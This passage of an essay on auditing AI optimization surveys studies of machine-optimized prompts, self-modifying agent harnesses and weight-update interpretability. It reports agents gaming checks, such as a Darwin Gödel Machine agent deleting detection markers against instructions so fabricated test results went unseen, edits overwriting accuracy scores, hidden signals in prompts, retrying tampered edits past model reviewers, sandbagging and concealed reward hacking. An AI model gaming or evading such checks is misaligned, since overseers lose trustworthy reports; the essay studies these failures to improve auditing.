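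It can be just as hard to tell from an edit whether it will help. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, collected about 20,000 pairs of consecutive prompts from the logs of three optimizers, using five models that included GPT-5.2. They recorded how much accuracy changed from each prompt to the next. For 2,095 of the pairs, they compared revisions that made a certain kind of edit with revisions that didn't, and weighted the pairs to balance differences in the earlier prompts, such as length. Four associations survived a correction for the number of comparisons:

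| Edit | Type of task | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adds reminders such as "make sure to" | Arithmetic | −10.3 points |
| Asks the model to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |
| Adds redundant or irrelevant material | Tasks done in sequence | −6.0 points |
| Encourages the model to monitor its reasoning | Tasks done in sequence | +6.2 points |

One of the inserted reminders was "Make sure to articulate the reasoning process clearly", which few reviewers would expect to go with worse arithmetic. But Gong and Wen stress that they found associations, not causes. Optimizers tend to add reminders when a prompt is already performing poorly, and they often change several things at once. The arithmetic result also comes mostly from one dataset, where the unadjusted difference was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on GSM8K. An auditor can get better evidence about a particular prompt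 by testing it with only the reminder deleted.

### The same prompt in different models

*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, notes that prompts are quite sensitive to the model and sometimes to details with no obvious reason to matter. With PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" beat "Let's work this out in a step by step way" by 13 points, but with text-bison the longer sentence was ahead by about one point. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the sentence came before the question for text-bison and at the start of the answer for PaLM 2-L.

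Battle and Gollapudi used the same position for all their models. On 100 problems with written reasoning, their encouraging messages raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35% to an average of 40% but lowered Llama2-13B's from 47% to an average of 45%. These differences are small, but they make a general rule about encouragement look doubtful.

Models differ in this way because each one's training determines how it fills the gaps in an instruction. Suppose the shop's prompt says "Be generous when a customer is upset". One model might apologize at length, while another pays any claim below the limit without checking it. Both follow the sentence, but an auditor who had tested only the first model would not know to expect the second's behavior. Rewording the prompt might not reveal the difference either, because each model might treat all the rewordings alike. A small paraphrase gap shows that the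 effect comes from the meaning the executor model gives the sentence, which may differ from the meaning the auditor gives it.

An audit therefore holds only for the prompt and model tested together. Han and Kim's results suggest that the auditor should also record settings such as the token limit. The shop can keep its test tickets, deletions and rewordings on file and rerun them when the prompt, model or settings change.

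### Hidden signals

A fluent prompt could in principle carry a message that no human reader would notice. An optimizer model might choose between "customer" and "client", or between "pay" and "refund", according to a code that the executor model can decode. A prompt with 40 such choices could carry 40 bits, enough to distinguish about a trillion messages.

A search that only selects by score is unlikely to produce an elaborate code. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates amounts to about 10 bits of selection. That is enough to find a phrase that happens to trigger a habit the executor model already has, as the sentence about a grading script did in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, but hardly enough to spell out a new rule. An optimizer model that used a code deliberately would not face this limit, but the executor model would have to understand the code. Such understanding seems most plausible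 when one model plays both roles, as in Battle and Gollapudi's searches and in Chen's tests on GPT-4.1-mini.

The experiments described so far give evidence that some phrases happen to work, but not that optimizer models deliberately write in code. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* predicts that an optimizer model that discovers a rewarded hack will describe it in plain English. The prompts that caused hacking without describing it don't show that the optimizer model was hiding anything, since examples or suggestive vocabulary could have had the same effect. Models can also pick up traits from training data that never mentions them, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) recovered prompts for such traits, and some of them don't state the trait plainly. But subliminal learning changes a model's weights,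 and a model that only reads a prompt might not respond to the same signals.

The paraphrase test is also an easy defense. Having a different model rewrite the prompt will probably scramble any code that depends on word choice. The shop can deploy the rewritten version if it does equally well on new tickets. If the behavior changes, the auditor knows to investigate the original wording. A signal in the order of topics or the choice of examples could survive the rewrite, so the auditor should vary those too.

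### A small classifier instead of a prompt

Some tasks may not need a prompted model. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) argues that a small model fine-tuned to sort texts into fixed categories is easier to audit than a large model with a prompt. This challenges the premise that prompts are easier to audit than weight updates.

The argument relies on attribution tools, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the answer. One of them, Integrated Gradients, starts from a blank input $x'$, moves gradually to the real input $x$, and adds up how strongly the score $F$ for a category responds to each number $x_i$ along the way:

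$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The contributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. If the score for "pay the refund" rises from 0.1 for a blank ticket to 0.9 for a real one, the tool might attribute 0.5 of the increase to "broken", 0.2 to "money back" and 0.1 to the remaining words. Valdes Gonzalez contrasts these attributions with prompted models' explanations of their own decisions, which can be unreliable. A company that runs its own classifier can also freeze it or restore an earlier version, whereas a provider can change a hosted model without notice.

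Valdes Gonzalez measured accuracy, speed and cost, but not how well anyone could audit the systems, so the claim about auditing is an argument, not an experimental result. Fine-tuned classifiers beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at sorting news articles and encyclopedia entries, matched the better of the two on short passages from film reviews, and were slightly behind on full reviews.

It is a good argument for narrow decisions. A classifier can be restricted to answering "pay", "refuse" or "hand to a colleague", and ordinary code can enforce the 100-dollar limit whatever it answers. Testing is also cheap. Valdes Gonzalez estimates that classifying a million film reviews costs about $12 with the smallest classifier and about $840 with GPT-4o, so an auditor with a fixed budget could try many more variations of a threatening message on the classifier.

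But attribution explains one answer at a time. It could reveal that the word "review" pushed a ticket toward "pay", but only after someone thought to try such a ticket. When a prompt states the exception, an auditor can find it before any customer writes in. To fix the classifier, the shop would have to retrain it on corrected examples and check what else had changed. Attribution also works on prompted models. Developers can compute gradients if they have the model's weights, and the ablation test gives a rough attribution for each sentence of a prompt even if they don't. The shop could also avoid unannounced changes by running an open model itself.

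The classifier can decide whether to pay a refund, but it can't talk with the customer. The shop would still need a language model for that, with a shorter prompt to audit.

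## Agent programs written by machines

A GEPA prompt usually fits on a page or two, so an auditor can read it in minutes. A search over the harness can produce a program of any size and keep changing it for months. The premise that auditing is tractable fails when the program grows faster than people can check it, or when recognizing a bad edit takes knowledge that the reviewer doesn't have.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

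*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that rewrites its own program. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that changes its code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the newer system tests each change on coding tasks instead.

The search keeps an archive of agents. The archive starts with one agent, a frozen language model with a tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round, the search picks a parent from the archive at random, favoring agents that score well and have few children. The parent reads the logs of its test runs, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code. The search then tests this modified version, the child, on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. A child that runs and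 can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. On SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects, 80 rounds raised the success rate from 20% to 50%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

Many of the changes are easy to follow. One child agent replaced a command that overwrote whole files with one that swaps a given piece of text for another, and makes no change if the text occurs more than once. Another attempt at finer editing contains a bug that readers can find if they check the code instead of trusting the command names. Its "insert" and "replace" commands for single words run the same line of code, so inserting a word also deletes the one already there.

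Agent searches differ in how much of the search process they can change. ADAS, an earlier system by Hu, Lu and Clune, uses a fixed agent to write new agents, so the writer never improves. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself, but it uses a fixed, human-written procedure to turn logs into proposals. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too, and its agents added a lasting memory and performance tracking to it. The scoring method stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parent agents in the main experiments.

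In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent rewrite a whole harness after searching the code, scores and logs of all earlier attempts. In the most demanding setting, the agent read a median of 82 files per round. A single evaluation could produce 10 million tokens of logs, which would take a person roughly 500 hours to read. On a text classification task, the agent's harnesses had a median accuracy of 50% when it was given the logs and 35% when it was given summaries instead. An auditor who reads only a summary of why a harness changed may likewise miss the details that prompted the edit.

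### A perfect score after two modifications

These agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log it wrote that six tests had passed and described what each had verified, although no test had run. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to search for agent code that would prevent these made-up tool calls.

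Zhang and colleagues had the agent record real tool calls with special markers. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to 1 point for logs without imitations, and up to 2 if the model also used a tool every time the program called the model. The final score was an average over three coding tasks. The researchers hid the detection code from the agents because they had found that agents gamed the score more often when the code was visible.

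The search ran for 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without gaming the detector. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls, then tried remedies such as deleting imitation calls from the model's output. Agent 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. In simplified form, the second one looks like this, with removed lines marked by a minus and added lines by a plus:

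```diff
  result = process_tool_call(name, input)
- log.add({TOOL_USED_MARKER: name})
- log.add({TOOL_INPUT_MARKER: input})
- log.add({TOOL_RESULT_MARKER: result})
+ # Use structured format instead of text markers
+ log.add({"tool_invocation":
+          {"name": name, "input": input, "result": result}})
```

The agent had instructions not to change the markers. Once the markers were removed, the detector could no longer detect invented test results, and the model could keep producing them.

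The diff shows that the markers were removed, but the comment presents the edit as a tidier log format, which is a reasonable goal. To recognize the trick, a reader had to know that a detector outside the program searched for those markers. Zhang and colleagues knew because they had built the detector. A reviewer who didn't know this could still have compared the diff with the instructions, and an automatic check that the marker names were still in the file would have caught the deletion. Someone who looked only at the scores would have deployed agent 114 over agent 96. If training had instead taught the model to leave the markers out of its imitations, a reviewer would have had no deleted lines to find.

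### Tampering in recorded runs

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for edits like this in the published records of five systems. They count an edit as tampering if it breaks an obligation, such as recording the real result or including every required test in an evaluation, regardless of the agent's intent or any effect on the score. In their opening example, two lines in a mostly harmless change overwrite an accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it.

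Real edits come without reliable labels, so they first built a test for auditors. They took recorded changes from three of the systems and had GPT 5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits, one tampered and one harmless, at the same place and with the same apparent purpose. GPT 5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, located 75% of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. They then ran Luna on the real records:

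| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Average findings in the final best agent's ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Ancestry unavailable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

AFlow searches over workflows, and ScientistOne is an automated research system that edits its workspace but doesn't evolve its harness. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the largest group of findings (30%) concerned how the system recorded results, as with the markers. Some findings from the first ten rounds of these two systems stayed in the winning lineage through runs of 80 to 100 rounds.

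These rates, including the 63% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, may overstate how often the systems cheated, because Luna judges many edits per round and any of them can set off a false alarm. If a round contained ten harmless edits, each with a 6.3% chance of a false alarm, Luna would flag at least one with probability $1 - 0.937^{10}$, or 48%. Ordinary edits are probably easier to clear than the ones in the test, which closely resembled tampering, and Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand. Still, differences in the size of the changes could account for part of the gap between AFlow and HyperAgents.

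Because early findings persist through the search, an auditor who reads only the finished program may miss a problem that began earlier. The program may be clean and short but have been selected because an ancestor recorded a false score. To avoid relying on the old scores, the auditor can retest the finished program with a grader that the search could not edit.

### Guards against failures that never happened

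An edit can also mislead a reader without affecting any score. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models records of a simple board game and asked them to choose guards, pieces of code that each block one kind of bad move. One guard blocked a "special-rule violation", which in this experiment meant illegal castling. Every move in the records was legal and labeled as legal, so the right choice was to add no guard. In 60 runs with unremarkable games, no model chose the castling guard. When some games repeated a square, the models chose it in 15 of 60 runs, saying that the repeated moves probably broke a special rule.

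One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and two models never chose the guard. The mistake also depended on a pattern that resembled a real board-game rule, instructions that mentioned failing games, and the lack of a statement that the list of rules was complete. Changing any one of these reduced the count to zero.

However, the guard came back under neutral instructions when the models worked in a loop that could add guards but never remove them. After four rounds, 11 of 60 runs had it. Because the guard did nothing, adding it did not lower the score, so there was no score-based reason to reject it. Runs without the guard acquired it in about 5% of rounds. If that rate stayed constant, the probability that a run would have it after 50 rounds would be $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%.

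Someone reading the shop's refund code could see that it checks for forged receipts, but would reasonably and wrongly assume that the check was added because customers had forged them. Wang and colleagues tested a defense that accepts a guard only if the model cites a recorded failure and a test confirms that the guard prevents it. In all 60 runs, the defense kept out the castling guard and admitted the useful guards. However, it relied on an exact test for illegal moves, and a shop has no equally exact test for what went wrong in a conversation.

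### Lines of code and hours of review

Evolved harnesses can still be small. In Xu (2026), *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, GPT-5.6 Sol expanded a 49-line program to 430 lines in five rounds, then to 524 in two more rounds on a new kind of task. The additions included a way to shorten long outputs and an independent check of the work. The evolved harness scored about five points higher than the original on tasks not used in the search.

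Hope, an agent that runs on the Ouroboros system, has a far larger program. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hope talks with people through seven channels and decides which changes to make to its own program. After 161 days the program had 175,755 lines, and the agent's history listed 1,085 commits (saved sets of changes) that modified it.

Studies of code review suggest how long people would need to check these programs. In one organization covered by *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), colleagues inspected code at a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68% of the defects. Programmers reviewing their own code read more than 700 lines an hour and found 14%. Part of this difference may come from who did the reading, but older experiments compiled in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) also found that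 faster reviewers detected fewer errors. In one, raising the speed from 150 to 750 lines an hour reduced the rate of detected errors by 78%. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) measured about 630 lines an hour in an industrial inspection, so reviewers don't always keep to the slower speeds that textbooks recommend.

As for the time available, *ReviewRanker* (2023) cites an average of four hours of code review a week for developers at Microsoft. Together, these figures give:

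| | Xu's harness (524 lines) | Hope (175,755 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection at 200 lines an hour | 2.6 hours | 879 hours |
| Quick reading at 700 lines an hour | 45 minutes | 251 hours |
| Inspection by one reviewer with four hours a week | Under a week | 220 weeks |

One person can inspect Xu's harness in a morning but would need more than four years to inspect Hope, which would have changed long before then. Reviewing only the changes would help, but Hope made about 47 commits a week. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites a median of four reviews per developer per week at Google. At that pace, reviewing Hope's commits would take 12 developers.

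The number of lines in an edit doesn't show how much it matters. Razzhigaev and colleagues point out that an agent may be able to switch its underlying model through an ordinary configuration change. A reviewer would see perhaps one altered line, but the switch could alter what the agent refuses to do and multiply its costs, without any visible change in how people use it.

More code doesn't reliably improve performance either. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compared 35 releases of a coding agent, Qwen Code CLI, all running the same model. The program became steadily more complex and nearly doubled its token use, but its effectiveness fluctuated without improving overall.

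### What fixed code can guarantee

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MOSS* that code is a better medium for improvements than prompts, because code takes effect whether or not the model complies, and compliance with prompts weakens as more instructions are added.

If the shop removes the bad-review exception from `check_tool_call` and every payment goes through that function, an auditor can rule out automatic refunds above 100 dollars without understanding the model.

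However, the code only sets a limit, and the model still decides whether to pay amounts below 100 dollars. If the exception stays in and `threatens_review` relies on a model, the same message may also get a different result on another day. The evolved harness in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise relies on both code and a model. Its code detects an empty submission and then prompts the model to add the missing files. It also holds back a submission once and prompts the model to check function names against the repository. Both interruptions always happen, but the model may follow the prompts badly or not at all. An auditor therefore has to identify which parts of a program depend on a model, and test those parts by running them.

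Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, measured how often stored instructions reach the model. Claude Code automatically loads "rules" when the agent opens a matching file, but shows only a short description of each "skill" and leaves the agent to decide whether to open it. The agent opened no skills in the 198 attempts where their descriptions were always visible. When Claude Code listed a skill only for matching files, the agent opened it in 28 of 66 attempts. An auditor reading the skill files would have spent much of the time on instructions that could not have affected the work.

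Reading code may not be enough to predict what it does, even when the code itself is deterministic. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their code-review step misses faults that appear only when the program runs, such as two processes interfering with each other. MOSS therefore uses the new version to replay the conversations that had gone wrong before asking the user to approve it. Such tests need to be repeated. Giampieri measured one unchanged harness twice on the same tasks and got results 3.3 points apart, a difference that could easily be mistaken for the effect of an edit.

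### Keeping programs small enough to check

In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe that people can often edit a single note or tool locally, while a change to the control flow affects more decisions and is harder to reverse. They also list harness bloat as an open problem. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) divides the harness into separate files, attaches a prediction to every edit, and checks the prediction against the next round's results. Ten rounds raised success on a set of command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%, so the system still improved under these constraints. *HarnessCompass* (2026) restricts what the editing model may change and improves different types of component separately before combining them.

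Separate files make an edit easier to find and undo, but Wei and colleagues note that a changed component can still cause failures elsewhere through its outputs or shared data. They also show how small losses accumulate. Let $R_s(H)$ be the error rate of harness $H$ on the tasks from round $s$. If each later round $u$ may raise that rate by at most $\varepsilon_{s,u}$, then

$$R_s(H_k) - R_s(H_s) \le \sum_{u=s+1}^{k} \varepsilon_{s,u}$$

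If each edit is allowed to lower the score on old tasks by half a percentage point, 80 accepted edits could together lower it by up to 40 points, even though each one passed its check. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating every change to a harness like a change to safety-critical software.

To prune instructions that no longer help, Cortex runs tasks several times with and without an instruction, and deletes it only if there is no measurable loss. It reached the expected verdict on six of eight instructions, but on only two of the four that Giampieri had planted with a known answer. It kept one useless skill, which the agent had never opened, because two tasks happened to pass less often without it. Cortex also does not delete anything it has not observed in use. That policy protects an instruction meant for a rare emergency, but it would also protect a phantom guard.

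A limit on size is simpler. Xu capped the number of lines each round could add, from 500 in the first round down to 100 in the fifth, after early runs without a cap had filled the harness with patterns that applied to single tasks. Those early runs suggest that coding models can't be relied on to favor coherent, general programs over hard-coded answers, although Lee and colleagues expect them to. It is unclear how much the cap helped, because it allowed 1,500 added lines over the five rounds and GPT-5.6 Sol's harness grew by only 381.

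Ouroboros requires a review before every ordinary change to its own program. Software first runs fixed checks and computes a fingerprint of the exact edit. A panel of models then reviews the edit, and the software checks the fingerprint again to make sure the edit hasn't changed. Ordinary edits can't touch the files that govern this process. There were 1,522 reviewed attempts in Hope's 161 days, and the panel recently blocked 63.5% of them. This rate doesn't measure how many bad edits the panel approved.

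### Models as reviewers

Human code review is less reliable than its reputation suggests. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that only about 1% of review comments concern security. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents should take over review, cites a study at Microsoft that found reviewers rarely catch deep logic errors.

In the harness-tampering test, GPT 5.6 Sol located 87% of the tampered edits and Claude Opus 5 located 84%, and each falsely flagged about 9% of the harmless ones. Sol had written the inserted edits, so it might do worse on tampering by other models. Checking all 1,801 test cases cost $244 with Sol and about $8 with Luna. At these prices, a company could have a model check every commit that Hope makes.

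Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits, ten of which have been tampered with. At Sol's rates, the model would flag about nine of the ten, along with 92 harmless edits. A person would then read about 100 edits instead of 1,000. Readable code still helps when a program is too large for anyone to read, because the model can point to two lines that overwrite an accuracy value and a person can confirm the finding in a minute without trusting the model's judgment.

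A person can't check what the model fails to flag. Two reviewers that each missed 13% of tampered edits would together miss under 2% if their mistakes were independent, but Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that model reviewers can share blind spots with the agent they review. An agent could also get a tampered edit through by trying repeatedly. If it rewrote a rejected edit and submitted five versions in all, and the reviewer had an independent 13% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through about half the time. Repeated attempts would be less likely to succeed against a reviewer that could see the earlier rejections.

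## How far weight changes can be read

Auditors can study a weight update without reading the adapter's numbers one by one. They can compare the model's internal activity before and after the change, train the model to describe the change, or give the numbers to another AI model. These methods improved considerably in 2025 and 2026, so the contrast premise, that a weight update is harder to read than a prompt with the same gain, needs testing against them.

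### Comparing activity before and after

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Fine-tuning shifts these numbers, even on texts that have nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the shift often reveals what the training was about.

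They ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same $N$ = 10,000 pieces of web text. In the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, and averaged over the texts:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x)\big)$$

The difference is still a list of numbers, but some techniques can turn it into words. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that only repeats words, replaces the last word's activations with the difference, and records what the model predicts next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predictions included "stocks" and "investments". Another technique, steering, adds a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model answers an ordinary request. In one case, a model had developed a preference for cats after training on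 sequences of numbers. When it was steered, its response to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist mentioned "a cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues gave such results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 models had been fine-tuned for. Most of the models had learned false facts or harmful advice. GPT-5 could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned versions of each model. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models and most of the details for 30%. Without the activation differences, it identified the broad purpose for only 39%, even with 50 prompts, and most of the details for 1%.

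These models were unusually easy targets, because everything in their training data shared a subject. A model trained only on documents about baking cakes can predict them better by leaning toward baking all the time, and the constant lean then shows up on unrelated text. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the part of the activations that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's values:

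$$\tilde{h} = P h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2}$$

Without the lean, all three tested models became worse at predicting their training documents, but two became better at predicting ordinary web text. This suggests that the lean was a form of overfitting.

If that is right, more varied training should leave fainter traces. Adding one page of web text for every ten training documents did weaken the traces substantially, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5. However, the mixing also made some models absorb the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, but a narrow stage at the end of training remained visible even when they compared the final model with the raw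 one.

The shop's adapter comes from narrow training, so this method would probably turn up words such as "refund" and "customer", which point to a topic the auditor already knows about. Only a few of the practice tickets involve the exception for bad reviews, so it would hardly make the model lean toward bad reviews all the time. A difference averaged over unrelated web text could easily miss the exception.

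Results on models with planted behaviors can overstate or understate how well an auditing method works. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reexamined 19 small models with planted quirks. Training on synthetic documents had left artifacts in the activations, which make methods like the one above look better than they would on a realistic model. But a simpler tool, which reads likely words directly from the activations, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Clumsy training can therefore make a quirk easier to find with one tool and harder to find with another, so success rates on such models shouldn't be taken as estimates for the models companies deploy.

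### Training a model to describe its own changes

A fine-tuned model already uses what it has learned, so with some training it might also be able to put it into words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, attempt this with a second adapter and call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They start from one model $M$ and fine-tune many copies of it in known ways. Each copy $M_i$ comes with a question $q_i$, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and the correct answer $y_i$. They then train a single LoRA adapter $A$ to make every copy answer correctly:

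$$\min_{A}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q_i)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means the adapter is switched on in that copy. Training changes only $A$, not the copies. If the copies are varied enough, $A$ should also work on a fine-tuned model that was not among them.

In the first test, each copy had a hidden topic. One copy, for example, brought up the NBA, but only if the user's message began with a particular code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. In the second test, each copy had learned from 100 news stories written around one headline, without ever seeing the headline, and the adapter had to make it state the headline. A model graded the answers from 1 to 5. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B:

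| | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter, same question | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter did very well on its own task and was nearly useless on the other. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect can't choose the right adapter. Goel and colleagues suspected that larger and more varied training sets would help.

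That turned out to be partly right. In April 2026, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues applied the idea to a Llama model with 70 billion weights in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained their main adapter on about 600 fine-tuned copies in six categories, including odd habits, hidden triggers and harmful role-play. They then trained it to prefer accurate reports to invented ones. They consider the larger model their most important improvement.

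They tested the adapter on the 56 AuditBench models, which combine two ways of planting a behavior with two ways of suppressing confessions. The adapter had not been trained on models like these. An AI agent with access to the adapter found the hidden behavior 59% of the time, though it needed only one of its ten guesses to be right. The next-best tool reached 53%. That tool must have used only the model's inputs and outputs, because the best earlier tool that looks inside the model reached 44%. The adapter therefore beat well-organized questioning by six points.

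A harder case was a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training. The model had 52 habits that earned higher scores, and it had been trained to conceal them. Across 100 questions, it revealed 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it. But it never stated the goal that connected them, which was to score well with the reward model. In Biddulph and Carroll's sycophancy task, the opening lines of the optimized prompt stated that the aim was to maximize reward. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because nobody had trained the prompt's optimizer to hide anything.

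Introspection adapters have a potential advantage over optimized prompts, which don't reveal habits the model had before the search. Shenoy and colleagues planted a behavior in a model, then trained an adapter on copies of that model without teaching it to report the behavior. With this adapter, the model described the behavior in 8 to 10% of its answers, compared with 22 to 26% when they planted the behavior after training the adapter. An auditor might therefore learn about the underlying frozen model as well as the latest change.

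The auditor would also get many false reports, though. Applied to the original model, the adapter often produced descriptions of behaviors from its training set that the model didn't have. The problem is easy to see in a test on sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. With a version of the adapter, two sandbagging models described something like sandbagging in 33% of their answers, but so did other models in about 16% of theirs. Suppose one model in ten sandbags and an auditor gets a single such answer. The probability that the model really sandbags is then

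$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.33}{0.1 \times 0.33 + 0.9 \times 0.158} \approx 0.19$$

Asking more questions would help, but less than the arithmetic for independent answers suggests, because a model is likely to repeat the same mistake.

In November 2026, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, addressed the shortage of training examples. Their adapter for a 14-billion-weight Qwen model had 520 fine-tuned copies to learn from and had practically memorized them after 300 steps. They made new examples by averaging the weights of two copies,

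$$\tilde{\theta} = \lambda\theta_i + (1-\lambda)\theta_j$$

and training the adapter to report both behaviors. This works because the average of two models fine-tuned from the same original usually behaves like a blend of them. On AuditBench, it raised the share of answers that correctly described the hidden behavior by 4.7 points, from roughly 15% to 20%. This counts individual answers, so it isn't comparable to the agent's 59%. In the most difficult of the four settings, the gain was only 0.4 points.

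Boëlle and colleagues also expect problems when the audited change comes from reinforcement learning, because their adapters are trained on copies fine-tuned on examples. This is a serious limitation for anyone worried about reward hacking. A company could add copies trained by reinforcement learning to the training set, but it would first have to know what each copy had learned.

### Reading the raw numbers

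In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could work directly with weights, which they called weight-space programming. According to Ahmed's summary of their results, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Astra could name the game a small network had learned to play, write a working game-playing network from scratch, and raise a small Qwen model's score on mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. A more telling result for auditing is that Astra couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, though it could when allowed to look at their attention patterns, which show how a model relates the tokens in a text.

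Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute began a three-day replication the day after the announcement. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could identify the games. Each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts from the weights alone but did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the numbers, so the models were evidently getting information from the weights.

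Most of that information came from the first layer. The games take place on a 10 by 10 grid, with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt listed what each input represented. Each number in the first layer therefore belongs to a known square and a known kind of object. If that kind of object never appeared on that square during training, the number stayed close to its small starting value. This makes the first layer almost a map of the game, and the critic Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code can turn it into a picture that people can read too.

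To test what Astra could work out beyond the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it described the player as catching moles by stepping on them and mistook the whacking action for one to avoid. In another game, the player is an asteroid falling toward a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout and direction of travel almost exactly, but it missed the shooting and called the game Frogger every time. It did better once on the third game, inferring that "up" and "down" must fire shots because the player never leaves the middle row. Most of what Astra missed was rules of behavior, which an auditor needs to know.

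Ahmed found a similar division when Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of networks that classify images. The model was good at arithmetic on the first and last layers, and worked out, for instance, that one network had stopped training after about three steps. It was much worse at identifying what a network had learned to recognize. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures in ten categories, it correctly found that the outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, it found the groups in their new places but named the categories in the usual order, so it labeled the outputs for automobiles and trucks "deer" and "horse". It also decided that a network for satellite photos had learned to recognize animals, and labeled the output for trees "frog". Most of these tests were run only once, and the model had to work through about 125,000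 weights without a calculator. Still, an auditor should be suspicious when such a reading matches something well known.

Another criticism is that the phrase "reading weights" has been used for very different activities. Goworek and colleagues cite Matthew Honnibal's observation that only three of the MIT experiments used raw weights alone, while every experiment on a language model also used Python code. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested these conditions separately. They trained small networks to predict deaths after a brain hemorrhage, using simulated patient data with planted relationships for Astra to find. Without tools, Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it was unreliable and found one type of relationship in only one of three attempts. With a calculation tool, it succeeded in all 39 attempts,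 on networks with up to 38,401 weights.

It did just as well when the tool gave it only the network's predictions, not its weights. Liu and Yang conclude that the ability to compute was what mattered for these audits. But their networks had at most 20 inputs, so a program could test the possibilities systematically. Nobody can do that with everything a customer might write to the shop, so looking inside a language model could be more useful.

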